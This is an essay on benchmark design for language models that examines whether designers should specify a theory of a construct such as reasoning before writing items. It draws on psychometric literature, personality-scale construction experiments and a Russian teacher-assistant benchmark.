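With m = 5, the formula gives the correlation for reasoning as a whole. Here are two possible cases:

| Case | w for each of the 2 tested facets | w for each of the 3 untested facets | Reasoning as a whole | Two-facet benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even links | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Uneven links | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

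Suppose the designers correctly predict a correlation of 0.52, but their benchmark leaves out three of the five facets. If the omitted facets are the ones that depend most on working memory, the benchmark's correlation is only 0.12, and a sample of about 50 unrelated models would usually be enough to show that something is wrong. If all five facets are equally related to working memory, the benchmark's correlation is 0.46, and it would take more than 1,500 models to distinguish this reliably from 0.52.

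The check is even weaker when the prediction doesn't specify a size. In Freiesleben's example, the prediction is only that the link is positive, and 0.46 clearly satisfies that. Even 0.12 is positive, although with 50 models nobody could be confident that the true value was above zero.

Results from real models may look more like the even case. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and Kearns cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac in which pairs of tests had an average correlation of 0.73. When nearly all scores rise together, a narrow reasoning benchmark will probably correlate with working memory even if it omits many facets of reasoning. Convergent evidence is therefore easy to obtain for language models but is of little use for detecting missing facets.

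A facet may also be missing from the network itself, and then comparing the benchmark with the network can't reveal it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate with each other, while reaction time and two other simple measures don't correlate with anything. The researcher concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then someone gives people a block puzzle, explaining the task by mime, and the scores correlate strongly with the first four parts. The researcher now has to widen the concept of intelligence, and knows this only because someone tried a task that the theory left out.

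### What to blame when a prediction fails

The fourth step is to resolve any conflict between the scores and the network. Suppose the network predicts that models' reasoning and working-memory scores will be correlated, but they aren't. The reasoning benchmark may leave out an important facet, the working-memory benchmark may be faulty, or the two abilities may be unrelated in language models. The failed prediction doesn't show which explanation is right, because it relied on both benchmarks as well as the network. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

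Cronbach and Meehl add that the study itself may have been unsuitable. In a benchmark study, for example, the sample of models might be too small or too uniform. Hagger, Gucciardi and Chatzisarantis (2017), in *On Nomological Validity and Auxiliary Assumptions*, advise researchers to state which results would count against a theory and which other assumptions its predictions depend on. For a benchmark, these assumptions might include that the models haven't seen the items and that the two tests use different formats. Designers can then check them before revising the benchmark or the theory.

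Freiesleben thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmark first. He argues that benchmark design is still immature and rigorous validation methods are developing only gradually, so a mismatch will often come from a weakness in the test. This is sensible when the theory has strong independent support. Cronbach and Meehl gave similar advice for theories confirmed by a lot of varied evidence, but they also described cases where the evidence for a test is so strong that researchers should change the theory instead.

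Freiesleben's own example shows how the theory could be at fault. He cites a 2008 paper by John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso for the prediction that reasoning is independent of emotional intelligence. But all three later helped write a paper that places emotional intelligence within CHC, as one of the broad abilities. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) expect it to correlate at around 0.60 with the other broad abilities, after correcting for unreliable scores.

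Suppose that models' scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence also correlate at 0.60. Designers who follow Freiesleben's network would conclude, by the calculation Cronbach and Meehl used for creativity, that at least 36% of the reliable differences in reasoning scores are irrelevant to reasoning. Designers who follow Mayer and colleagues would have expected this correlation. If the first group doubted the benchmark before they doubted the network, they might spend months removing a correlation that belongs there.

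Revising benchmarks to fit a theory can also make the theory look better supported than it is. McGrew describes a similar criticism of the Woodcock–Johnson intelligence tests, whose developers used early versions of CHC to design the tests and then used the results as evidence for the theory. He accepts that this was a fair concern in the early years, but thinks it no longer matters because other researchers have found support for CHC. In one study, more than 3,900 people took tests from six sets, and the results supported CHC's classification of 65 of the 66 tests.

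Designers who change the network instead are in effect redefining the construct. Cronbach and Meehl therefore wanted the new version tested on fresh data, normally before publication. Otherwise designers could explain away any failed prediction by adjusting the theory to fit the scores they already had. Even if every prediction succeeds, according to Freiesleben, designers can conclude only that the benchmark measures reasoning relative to the network they chose.

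For people who use benchmarks, Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test, so these users don't have to settle whether the test or the theory is wrong. While the evidence conflicts with the best available theory, a company that wants a model with good reasoning can use a reasoning score to decide which models to examine more closely, but it should not base its final decision on that score.

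## The argument for theory before test, premise by premise

Freiesleben argues in only a few sentences that researchers should design a nomological network before constructing any test. He observes that they often begin by designing a benchmark for something as complex as reasoning, which psychologists consider "not good practice". The test may then miss relevant parts of the construct, and this danger is serious for language models because designers so often use whatever data are available.

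Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. A claim that a model has a complex capability covers all the relevant facets of that capability.
2. Without a specification written beforehand, nobody can say which facets a benchmark leaves out.
3. Benchmarks built from available data leave out facets systematically, not at random.
4. Specifying the network first reduces these omissions.
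5. Sound practice in psychological testing follows this order.

If all five are true, designers should specify the network before they write or collect items.

Freiesleben states premises 4 and 5 more or less outright. He states part of premise 3, that designers often choose data because they are available, but does not say that the resulting gaps follow a pattern. Premise 1 is implicit in his remark that people who hear that a model can reason expect it to handle both mathematics and legal cases. He never states premise 2, but without it designers would have no reason to write the specification before the items rather than after.

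### Freiesleben's sources

The phrase "not good practice" comes from the psychologist Oliver Wilhelm's chapter on measuring reasoning in *Handbook of understanding and measuring intelligence* (2005), which he edited with Randall Engle. According to Freiesleben, Wilhelm was criticizing the practice of designing tests of complex constructs directly. A designer could avoid that by building separate tests of syllogisms and number sequences, without any theory of how reasoning relates to memory or emotion. Wilhelm's criticism therefore supports dividing a construct into parts better than it supports writing a whole network first.

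Freiesleben cites Strauss and Smith (2009) on the danger that a test will miss parts of its construct. *Construct Validity* is their review of how clinical psychologists validate their measures. Strauss and Smith advise researchers to define a construct carefully and then select items that represent the definition, but they are more worried about tests that combine several constructs in one score. They mention lost coverage mainly as a risk of splitting a construct too far, until each part is only as broad as a single item.

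### What a claim about a capability covers

Strauss and Smith also report figures that help to show why premise 1 matters. Conscientiousness, a personality trait, has several facets, and in 1995 Costa and McCrae compared how well two of them predicted different aspects of people's performance at work:

| Facet | Service orientation | Reliability as an employee | Sales potential |
|---|---|---|---|
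| Dutifulness | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Achievement striving | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Suppose a test labelled "conscientiousness" contained only questions about achievement striving. An employer who used it to find reliable staff would be choosing almost at random, because the correlation between achievement striving and reliability is only 0.02. The employer would have understood the word "conscientiousness" correctly, but the test would have left out reliability.

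The premise doesn't require items for every facet. When facets are highly correlated, a test of two can support a claim about all five, as in the earlier illustration with r at 0.8. But designers can rely on this only if they have checked that the untested facets rise and fall with the tested ones, and that training for the benchmark hasn't broken the correlation. To check this, they have to know what the untested facets are.

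### Finding a gap after the benchmark exists

Researchers have found gaps in benchmarks whose designers never wrote a theory. METR found one by asking maintainers to review code that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and another appeared when real people used the models in the medical-advice experiment. So premise 2 is false if it means that only a prior specification can reveal a gap.

Still, finding gaps this way takes a lot of time and effort. METR published its study more than two years after SWE-bench appeared, and the medical experiment needed more than a thousand participants. The method also requires an outcome that people accept as the standard for the ability being tested. Maintainers decide whether a software project accepts a change, but nobody has equivalent authority to decide whether a model reasons well. And as the comparison of MedQA with hospital records showed, a disappointing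 result may have several explanations, only one of which is a missing facet.

Expert review is cheaper, and designers can arrange it before they release a benchmark. In a typical review, experts judge how well each item fits the domain. This is a good way to find items that don't belong, but reviewers who look only at the existing items may overlook missing ones. A reviewer who notices that a reasoning benchmark has no legal arguments must be comparing it with some idea of what reasoning includes. That idea is already a specification, even if the reviewer never wrote it down, and a reviewer with a different idea would find different gaps.

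Review of a test can stall when nobody has decided what the test should measure. Therapists use the Subjective Units of Distress Scale, for example, to have patients rate how bad an experience is with a single number. *Rethinking the Subjective Units of Distress Scale* points out that the instructions refer to the worst anxiety the patient has ever felt, although the scale's name refers to distress. A high score might reflect fear, frustration or a general sense of being overwhelmed. Reviewers can't say whether the scale is too narrow until someone decides which of these it should cover.

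Premise 2 holds only in a weaker form. Finding and naming a gap requires a specification, but it can come after the test, and people other than the test's developers can write it, as the US government did with O*NET.

Writing the theory first still has two advantages. First, the usual statistical checks on a finished test can only help designers remove items. *Constructing Validity* (Clark and Watson, 1995), a guide to building psychological scales, explains that these analyses can identify weak or unrelated items but are "powerless to detect content that should have been included but was not". Second, designers who already have 2,000 finished items may be tempted to define the construct as whatever those items cover. The benchmark would then match its definition perfectly, and a reader who compared only the two would find nothing wrong.

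### What a plan can do about missing data

The SWE-bench figures support premise 3 well, because some kinds of work became benchmark items far more often than others. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct this imbalance.

A specification doesn't make the missing data available either. Freiesleben's first example of what we expect from a good reasoner includes navigating complex legal cases, but his worked example has number sequences, syllogisms and search problems, all with answers a program can check. He includes only some of the tasks to keep the example readable, so legal argument might well appear in a full version. But the designers would still need someone to write the cases and a fair way to mark the answers. Without both, the benchmark would leave out legal argument even though the theory included it.

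In that situation, the designers at least know about the gap, so they can seek funding for human markers or say in the paper that the score doesn't cover legal argument. If they had started from the available data, they might never have noticed the gap.

### Which parts of the network prevent omissions

A nomological network contains both a list of a construct's facets and a set of relations between the construct and other things. Most of the protection against omissions comes from the list. A designer can't work out that a reasoning test needs syllogisms from knowing that reasoning should correlate with working memory, although knowing this can sometimes help reveal a gap after the test is written, as the earlier calculation showed.

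Psychologists use a method called facet design, which relies on a list of the construct's parts. *Methods for questionnaire design* describes how the researcher makes an inventory of the construct's domain, divides it into aspects, and crosses them so that every combination gets items. ("Facet" has a slightly different meaning here, since each aspect has several values.) For reasoning, a designer might cross two kinds of inference (deductive and inductive) with three kinds of material (words, numbers and diagrams). That makes six cells, and an empty one is easy to spot. Researchers test the assumed structure against data afterwards, but theory about how the construct relates to other variables does not play a central role. A team worried only about coverage could therefore get much of the protection Freiesleben wants without specifying those relations.

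Outside relations can still help when they come with an explanation. Strauss and Smith describe a 1990 study by Carpenter and colleagues of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test made up of grids of related figures. Carpenter and colleagues proposed that people find these problems hard when they have to hold a lot in working memory, and that this load depends on the number and complexity of the relationships among the figures. They then made problems that varied systematically in both ways, and the results supported the theory. Knowing only that reasoning correlates with working memory gives a benchmark designer little guidance, but a designer who knows why they correlate can see that a benchmark of problems with a single simple relationship would leave out something important.

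Looking at neighbouring constructs can also help with the list. Clark and Watson advise anyone writing a measure of hopelessness to review measures of depression and pessimism too, and then to consider what separates hopelessness from anxiety, guilt and other negative feelings. They think a good theory states what a construct is not as well as what it is. Setting those limits mostly protects against irrelevant content, but a designer who reads that widely is also likely to find aspects of hopelessness they had not thought of.

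### Theories that leave something out

A more serious problem for premise 4 is that theories have gaps too. A team that faithfully followed CHC's list of reasoning abilities, which omits planning, would build a benchmark with no planning tasks. Designers without a theory might include some just because they happened to have a collection of planning puzzles.

As a remedy, the psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed in a 1957 monograph that the first pool of items should cover everything that might belong to the trait "according to all known alternative theories", not only the developer's own. The pool should be deliberately too broad, since developers can cut irrelevant items later. Clark and Watson still considered the monograph the most complete account of theory-based test construction almost forty years after it appeared.

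Suppose any one theory of reasoning has a 20% chance of leaving out a given facet. If three theories were independent, combining them would reduce that chance to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Theorists read each other and tend to study the same tasks, so their omissions overlap and the true figure would be higher. Even so, the combined list of facets can't be shorter than the list from any one of the theories.

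The rule may be harder to apply to language models than to people, because its second half requires finding the items that don't belong. Psychologists do this partly by looking for items that are unrelated to the rest. But when nearly every score rises with a model's size, an irrelevant item may correlate with reasoning items almost as well as a relevant one does. Designers who begin with a broad pool may then need a theory to decide what to cut. Without one, they would replace construct underrepresentation with Messick's other threat, construct-irrelevant variance, because the benchmark would leave little out but measure a good deal besides reasoning.

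Defenders of theory-first design can also reply that an omission in a published theory is easier to see and dispute. We can argue about whether planning belongs to reasoning because Freiesleben and the psychologists who describe CHC have each written down a list. If a benchmark's designers had just collected puzzles, a critic would have to guess from the items what the designers thought they were measuring. This reply works for facets that somebody has already thought of. But a facet that no theorist has considered will be missing from every list, and people will probably discover it only when a high-scoring model fails at something unexpected.

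### Whether psychologists work in this order

Guides to test construction mostly support premise 5. Lambert and Newman (2022), in *Construct Development and Validation in Three Practical Steps*, tell researchers to conceptualise the construct, turn it into a measure, and then assess the evidence for the measure's validity. They see these steps as the core of earlier guides that built on Loevinger's work, including Clark and Watson's from 1995 and 2019. *Item Selection as the Cause and Solution to Validity Problems in Psychology* likewise puts defining the universe of possible items before writing any. Zickar (2020), in *Measurement development and evaluation*, comes closest to Freiesleben's advice, recommending that researchers define the construct and outline a nomological network in advance.

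The first step in these guides is often quite modest. Clark and Watson call a precise and detailed conception of the construct a critical first step, and suggest writing a brief formal description of it. Clark's description of exhibitionism, for a personality questionnaire, covered a range from normal behaviour to an extreme marked by vanity, exaggerated emotion and constant attention-seeking. But Clark and Watson say developers don't need "a fully articulated set of interrelated theoretical concepts" before they begin. They want developers to think about the theory first because this makes a scale more likely to be useful.

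Premise 5 describes what psychologists recommend better than what they do. Clark and Watson examined 41 articles on scale development from one journal and found that most developers had started with a large pool of items and reduced it. They couldn't tell whether the developers had sampled the construct broadly or had only dropped items that performed badly. *Content Validation Guidelines* reports that researchers use other validation methods more often than they check whether items sample a construct's content, and suggests this as one reason why organisational psychology still has trouble matching its measures to its constructs. Simms (2008) blames inadequate methods for the many published measures that fall far short of what is claimed for them.

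### Measures that came before their theories

The thermometer worked before anyone could explain why. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people began with the vague idea that some objects feel hotter than others. A column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness, but its height was related to how hot things felt, and different observers got similar readings. The thermometer also made other observations more regular. For example, samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading, and the pressure of a gas was almost linearly related to the height of the mercury. By the time physicists worked out the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of particles too small to see, the thermometer had already replaced touch as the standard.

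Similarly, teachers' opinions first justified the Binet scale, but psychologists came to trust the scale more than those opinions. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to lifting oneself by one's bootstraps, but consider it legitimate. A rough standard can be good enough to identify a better measure, which then replaces the standard.

These histories rule out a strict version of premise 5, that a theory must be complete before anyone can measure anything. They are weaker evidence against listing the facets of a complex construct first. Temperature is a single quantity, so a thermometer can't leave out half of it the way a reasoning benchmark can leave out deduction. The makers of thermometers and intelligence tests could also check their early attempts against something, while the designers of a reasoning benchmark may have no check as good as touch was for temperature.

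We also remember the thermometer because it succeeded. Strauss and Smith describe a less successful test, the Woodworth Personal Data Sheet, a 1919 questionnaire meant to help the US Army screen out men who might be vulnerable to shell shock. Woodworth took its 116 questions from case histories of people identified as neurotic, and dropped any that at least half of an ordinary group answered in the troubling direction. The remaining questions ranged from memory loss to fidgeting to unease at crossing a wide street. Scores didn't distinguish college students from people with acknowledged neuroses, and they didn't correlate with teachers' ratings of emotional stability.

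Woodworth's questions seem to a modern psychologist to be about several different constructs, and a written specification might have made this obvious. But Strauss and Smith point out that he had to rely on a very incomplete understanding of mental illness. Any theory he wrote first would probably have been bad.

For some decades psychologists got around this problem by doing without theory. They chose items entirely by whether the answers predicted some outcome, a method called criterion keying. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that clinicians still use, came from this approach. Its developers derived one of its scales from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Cronbach and Meehl note that other groups later scored high on it too, including professional actors, hunters who had carelessly shot someone, and nurses whose supervisors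 described them as unafraid of mental patients. They say an experienced clinician could have guessed all of these, but explaining the guesses requires at least a sketch of a theory, which in this case came after the scale.

Strauss and Smith think that what psychologists learned from such tests helped make better theories possible, and that those theories then required better tests. If they are right, a rule against building a test without a good theory would have delayed the theories as well as the tests.

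Cronbach and Meehl also treat evidence as bearing on the theory and the test together. They write that "we do not first 'prove' the theory, and then validate the test", or do the reverse. This seems to conflict with Freiesleben's order, but it only means that researchers can't prove a theory before using tests. They can still write the theory down first. Clark and Watson read the 1955 paper as requiring researchers to state their concepts and how they are related, then find ways to measure them, and then test the relations.

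The professional recommendations of the time classed an outline of the theory behind a test as only "very desirable" in a test manual, not "essential". Cronbach and Meehl explain that even this went beyond what test authors were then doing.

### When theorists disagree

Reasoning is a contested construct, like many others that benchmarks are meant to measure. Designers who must choose a theory first may spend years arguing over which one to use, or adopt one that many readers reject.

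Cronbach and Meehl accepted that some people would reject a given theory. They asked for a network stated clearly enough for others to accept or reject, so a specification can be adequate without persuading everyone. Someone who rejects the theory can't accept the validation based on it either, and has to validate the test again for their own version of the construct. That is extra work, but the person knows it is needed. If the designers state no theory, the disagreement remains, and two readers can interpret the same reasoning score differently without ever finding out.

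Designers can lighten the burden by reporting a score for each facet. Strauss and Smith argue for this on other grounds. Neuroticism, for example, includes angry hostility and self-consciousness, which correlate at only 0.37. Someone high in the first and low in the second can get the same total as someone with the opposite pattern, so the total doesn't distinguish them. If a benchmark reports separate scores for induction, deduction and planning, a reader who thinks planning isn't part of reasoning can ignore the planning score. But a reader who wants a planning score can't get one from a benchmark that never tested planning, which is another reason to start with too many facets.

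Freiesleben discusses a deeper objection from Denny Borsboom, who doubts that a construct's place in a network can identify it, because few if any psychological terms have enough well-defined relations to other terms. Freiesleben replies that the problem may be the sparse networks psychologists have had to use. It is hard to test the same people on dozens of constructs, but easy to run another benchmark on the same language model. He is probably right that richer networks are possible for models. But the extra relations would come from test results, so designers could have them only after building many tests.

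### A specification that designers expect to revise

Freiesleben doesn't hold the strict view, since his procedure lets designers update either the benchmarks or the network when scores and theory conflict. Borsboom, by Strauss and Smith's account, thinks researchers should begin with precise, fully developed theories, and that anything less does the field a disservice. Lee Anna Clark and Michael Kane answered that psychologists know too little for any theory to be more than an approximation. Strauss and Smith agree with Clark and Kane, and recommend testing partly developed theories and using the results to improve them. The case for this seems even stronger with language models, whose abilities researchers have studied for a much shorter time.

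A specification can also be too vague to help. Strauss and Smith cite Cronbach's 1988 warning that when a theory is weak, researchers can present almost any correlation as evidence of validity. If a specification said only that reasoning "involves a range of cognitive skills", any benchmark would match it.

Under the version of the argument that survives these objections, designers should publish a provisional specification before they collect items. It should list the facets that any serious theory of the construct includes, give a reason for each one they leave out, and set roughly how many items each facet will get. Loevinger wanted the shares to match each facet's importance, but Clark and Watson concede that the ideal proportions are usually unknown, so the first figures will be guesses. The specification should also include at least one prediction that could turn out to be wrong. It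 can omit most of the network's outside relations until the designers know more.

The designers would then alternate between writing items and analysing the results, as Clark and Watson recommend. If an analysis showed that a facet had too few items to measure reliably, they would write more. If it showed that what looked like the two ends of one scale were separate abilities, they would change the specification.

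Each change to the specification also changes what the score means. Suppose the designers add planning in the benchmark's second year. A new model that scores 75 on the revised version may not reason better than an older one that scored 70 on the original, because the two versions measure slightly different constructs. To compare the models, the designers would have to run the older one on the new items.

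## Whether tests built from theory have turned out better

Psychologists have directly tested whether starting from theory produces better tests. They built personality questionnaires in several ways and compared how well each one predicted something outside the questionnaire. The differences were much smaller than a supporter of theory-first design might expect. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on language-model benchmarks, but two projects have applied psychologists' methods to these benchmarks.

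### Three ways to build a personality scale

A personality scale is a set of questions whose answers add up to a score for one trait. Suppose a psychologist wants a scale for dominance and has several hundred questions to choose from.

In the deductive strategy, the psychologist starts with a theory or definition of dominance and picks questions that fit it, such as "Do you like to take charge?" In the inductive strategy, the psychologist gives all the questions to a large group of people, looks for sets of answers that tend to go together, and only then decides what each set measures. In the external strategy, the psychologist finds people already known to be dominant, perhaps because their friends say so, and keeps any question that these people answer differently from others, even if nobody can explain why.

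A benchmark designer could use any of the three. To measure programming ability, they could write tasks from a list of what programmers do, keep the tasks on which models' results correlate, or keep the tasks that best separate models whose code gets accepted from models whose code doesn't.

The external strategy, also called criterion keying, produced the original MMPI. In *Measurement*, Revelle and Garner group the MMPI with Strong's 1927 test of vocational interests, whose items were also chosen because they separated known groups. Such tests could predict the outcomes they were built for, but every new outcome needed its own validation study, and Revelle and Garner think this work produced little cumulative knowledge. When psychologists revised the MMPI, they gave more weight to the content of the questions, according to *objective personality*.

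### Little difference in prediction

In 1967, Hase and Goldberg compared scales built by theoretical, external and inductive strategies and found no difference in their average validity, meaning how well they predicted an outside criterion. In a 1972 follow-up, Goldberg found that the external strategy was probably slightly better for criteria that are hard to predict.

*Construction strategies for multiscale personality inventories* (Burisch, 1978) repeated Goldberg's study with 138 students. Burisch used variants of all three strategies to build sets of scales from a common pool of questions, then compared the scores with peer ratings of the students on 21 traits. Again, the choice of strategy made very little difference to validity. A sample of 138 is too small to reveal a small difference on any single trait, because a correlation of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.08. But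 a large and consistent advantage for one strategy should have shown up across 21 traits.

The deductive scales were considerably shorter and took much less effort to build. A psychologist using this strategy doesn't need to test hundreds of people before choosing the questions, or to find a group already known to have the trait. If the strategies predict equally well, these savings are a good reason to start from a definition, though Freiesleben gives a different one.

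As Simms notes, Burisch argued in 1984 that scales written simply to fit a theory can be as valid as scales built by more rigorous methods. Simms warns that these theory-based scales often have poor discriminant validity, so a dominance scale might predict ratings of sociability just as well as ratings of dominance. Burisch's 1978 study would not reveal this problem, because it measured validity by simple correlations between scales and ratings of relevant traits.

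One comparison, Broughton's (1981) *Comparative validity of a prototype scale construction strategy*, did find that one strategy worked best. Broughton used each of six strategies to build eight scales from the Adjective Check List, a questionnaire on which people mark the words that describe them. The questionnaire was given to 234 fraternity members at the University of British Columbia. The 21 criteria for judging the scales were eight peer ratings of traits such as dominance and aggression, the men's average grades, and 12 peer nominations of the men who were highest or lowest in qualities such as leadership and athletic potential.

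Broughton compared six strategies for choosing test items. Four were traditional, including an external strategy and a "rational" strategy based on judgment, and a fifth picked words at random. The sixth was Broughton's own prototype strategy, in which people rate how typical each item is of a trait and the researcher keeps the most typical ones. Broughton used double cross-validation, fitting a prediction formula on each half of the sample and testing it on the other half, so that fitting chance patterns would not inflate a formula's score. The prototype strategy did better than all the others, and significantly better than the rational strategy it was designed to improve on.

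This result supports thinking about what a trait means before choosing items, but it doesn't show that formal theory helps, because the prototype strategy relies on what people ordinarily mean by a word like "dominant". The equivalent for a reasoning benchmark would be to ask many people which tasks are the clearest examples of reasoning and include those. This could be useful if the score is meant to match what readers understand by "reasoning", but people might overlook parts of reasoning that only a specialist would think of.

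Together, these experiments count against the claim that tests built from theory usually predict better than tests built from data. Psychologists looked for this advantage in more than a dozen comparisons over two decades, and the best-known of these comparisons showed no such advantage.

### What these experiments could not detect

The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether theory prevents omissions. In the studies by Burisch and Broughton, all the strategies drew on the same pool of questions. If the pool has no questions about some part of a trait, every strategy will miss that part, so comparing them can't reveal the omission.

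The earlier illustration with five facets shows how this could happen. Suppose the pool covers only two of the five, and each pair of facets has a correlation of 0.2. No scale that adds up questions from this pool can correlate more than 0.77 with the full construct. Three strategies might produce scales that correlate 0.73, 0.74 and 0.75 with it, and a researcher would conclude that the choice of strategy hardly matters, although all three scales leave out three of the five facets.

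The pool of questions can be a poor match for the trait. *Comparison of test construction strategies* (Brown, Morgan and Kihlstrom, 1989) reports on eight scales meant to distinguish successful athletes from unsuccessful ones, including two built by an empirical strategy and five by an intuitive one. All the questions came from the MMPI, which was designed to detect mental illness. If the MMPI had no question about how someone trains or recovers from a defeat, a psychologist with an excellent theory of athletic success could not have added one.

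Freiesleben's argument is mostly about an earlier stage, when designers decide which items to write or collect. A common pool makes the comparison of selection methods fairer, but it removes most of the opportunity for a theory to help. A better test of his argument would have let each team write its own items.

Judging scales by how well they predict an outcome can also favour a test that covers less of the construct. Of the two facets of conscientiousness discussed earlier, achievement striving correlated with sales potential at 0.22 and dutifulness at only 0.06. Unless the two facets were negatively correlated, a scale that combined them equally would correlate with sales potential at no more than 0.20, so it would predict less well than achievement striving alone. (The correlations sum to 0.28, and dividing by the standard deviation of the total, which is at least √2, gives at most 0.198.)

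Most of the criteria in these studies were peer ratings. A student's friends may have seen only part of how the student behaves, so their ratings may omit some of the same facets as the scale. Burisch called for more attention to measuring the criteria.

Finally, the theories in these studies could have very little detail. When Ashton and Goldberg compared externally built scales with intuitive ones in 1973, both laymen and experts wrote the intuitive scales. A layman's idea of sociability is much less detailed than a nomological network. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a detailed theory would add to a rough definition.

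### When similar questions make a narrower test

More recent data show how the inductive strategy can lead to construct underrepresentation. Researchers who use it often look for questions whose answers correlate strongly, because this makes the total score more consistent. In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Revelle (2024) argues that this preference has led psychologists away from useful tests.

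Revelle's argument uses the same formula as the earlier calculation about working memory, with questions in place of facets and an outcome in place of working memory. Suppose a scale has k questions, each correlates with the outcome at v on average, and any two of them correlate with each other at r on average. Then

correlation of scale and outcome = kv / √( k + k(k − 1)r ).

The correlation between questions, r, appears only in the denominator, so a higher r makes the prediction worse. For example, ten questions might each correlate with the outcome at 0.3. If they correlate with each other at 0.4, the scale correlates with the outcome at 0.44. If they correlate with each other at only 0.1, the scale correlates with the outcome at 0.69, because the questions overlap less. But coefficient alpha, the most common measure of a scale's consistency, is 0.87 in the first case and 0.53 in the second,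 so a researcher who chose the scale with the higher alpha would pick the one that predicts much worse.

Revelle shows the same effect with data that Athenstaedt published in 2003 on how often people do stereotypically feminine or masculine household jobs. Five questions are about jobs such as ironing and sewing on a button, and five about jobs such as changing fuses and shovelling snow. Answers within each set correlate strongly, but the two sets are almost unrelated. Revelle used them to predict a person's gender:

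| Questions in the scale | Correlation with gender | Share of score variance due to one common factor |
|---|---|---|
| Five feminine jobs | 0.56 | 71% |
| Five masculine jobs | 0.52 | 69% |
| One of each | 0.67 | 11% |
| Five of each | 0.74 | 15% |

Two questions on different kinds of job predicted gender better than five on the same kind. The mixed scales clearly don't measure just one thing, since one common factor accounts for at most 15% of the variance in their scores. The ten-question scale still has an alpha of 0.77, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, so alpha would not have revealed this. But someone who insisted that a scale measure a single thing would have kept only one set of questions, and predicted gender less well.

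A benchmark designer could make the same mistake. If models' scores on planning problems barely correlate with their scores on a large set of logic problems, a routine consistency check will flag the planning problems as bad items. Removing them would make the benchmark more consistent, but it would lose a facet of reasoning. A designer whose specification includes planning has a reason to keep them.

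Revelle concludes, however, that psychologists should pay more attention to predicting real outcomes, as the developers of vocational tests did, not that they need better theories of their constructs. The external strategy would also have kept both sets of household jobs, because both predict gender. Jane Loevinger argued in 1957 that a test built only to predict an outcome adds no more to psychology than a rule for boiling an egg adds to chemistry. Revelle replies that boiling an egg sometimes matters more in practice than spending years on chemistry.

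Whether a benchmark needs a theory behind it depends on what people want from it. A company that needs a model to sort insurance claims can collect a few hundred old claims, see which models sort them correctly, and ignore theories of reasoning. Someone who wants to say that a model reasons well has no single outcome for the test to predict, and neither does a company that plans to use the model for tasks it hasn't thought of yet.

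### A benchmark built from a teacher's job description

Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark*, give one of the most detailed accounts of building a benchmark in the order psychologists recommend. They wanted to know whether a language model could work as a teacher's assistant in Russia. They based their method on evidence-centred design, a framework for educational tests that asks designers to justify what they want to claim about the test-taker, which tasks would produce evidence for that claim, and how each response counts as evidence.

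The researchers began with Russia's official professional standard for teachers and picked out duties that a teacher might hand over to an assistant, such as grading homework, suggesting lesson materials and keeping records. From these they wrote a list of what the model should be able to do. Experts then divided the knowledge involved into 16 areas, from classroom management to multicultural education, and each area into smaller units. The researchers also chose three increasing levels of depth from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals: reproducing information, understanding it, and applying it to a new situation.

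They combined these into a blueprint that set out which skill, topic and level each item should test. Once the blueprint was ready, 34 specialists, including teachers, school principals and university professors, started writing questions. Every question went through three rounds of review, by subject experts, testing experts and the project's managers. The result was 3,936 original multiple-choice questions.

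GPT-4, the only model tested, answered 39.2% of the questions correctly. It scored 61.0% on classroom management but only 28.2% on project-based learning. GPT-4 is now long out of date, so the scores don't show whether current models could assist a teacher. They do show that a blueprint makes a poor result in one area easy to find and interpret. Collecting 3,936 questions about education from the web might not have produced enough on project-based learning to reveal a weakness there.

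The results by depth are less clear. The published totals are higher than the overall score at all three levels, which is impossible if every question belongs to one of them. Averaging the published scores for the 16 areas gives more plausible figures:

| Level | Published total | Average of the 16 areas |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 43.9% | 39.5% |
| Comprehension | 48.2% | 40.6% |
| Application | 41.0% | 35.1% |

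Either way, application was the hardest level, as Kardanova and colleagues expected, but reproducing facts was not the easiest. They suggest that this was partly because they had deliberately left out very simple factual questions. That may well be true, but they offered this explanation after seeing the scores. The explanation would be more convincing if they had added some simple questions and shown that the order changed.

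Their method also conflicts with their own warning that if designers set out to write questions a model can't answer, the questions will stop reflecting what matters in a teacher's work. They advised their question writers to avoid popular sources and authors, and left out simple facts because models already do well on them. A teacher's assistant needs to know simple facts too, so GPT-4's score on the remaining questions probably understates how much of the job's knowledge it had.

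The scoring may have lowered the result further. Some questions had several right answers, and the model got credit only if it chose all of them and no others. With four options there are 15 possible sets of answers, so guessing is much less likely to succeed than on an ordinary four-option question. The score of 39.2% therefore isn't comparable to the same score on MMLU.

More seriously, the benchmark leaves out much of what its specification describes. The listed skills include designing a learning programme for an individual student, preparing assignments, and reviewing students' work and writing a report on it. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model recognises a suitable programme, but a model that picks the right one may be unable to design one. The researchers chose multiple choice because software can mark the answers and many other benchmarks use it. They acknowledge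 that it may not capture more complex thinking and want to add open-ended questions.

The need for answers that are easy to check led even this careful project to underrepresent its construct, as it has many benchmarks built from available data. The specification did not prevent the gap, but anyone can easily see it by comparing the list of skills with the questions, and the researchers can use the same comparison to decide what to add next.

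Kardanova and colleagues did not compare the scores with anything outside the test, such as teachers' opinions of models they had used. They also left the statistical analysis of the questions to a later paper. Their project shows that a team can build a large benchmark from a specification, but not that its scores predict a model's usefulness to teachers better than an existing benchmark's would.

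### One set of answers, scored two ways

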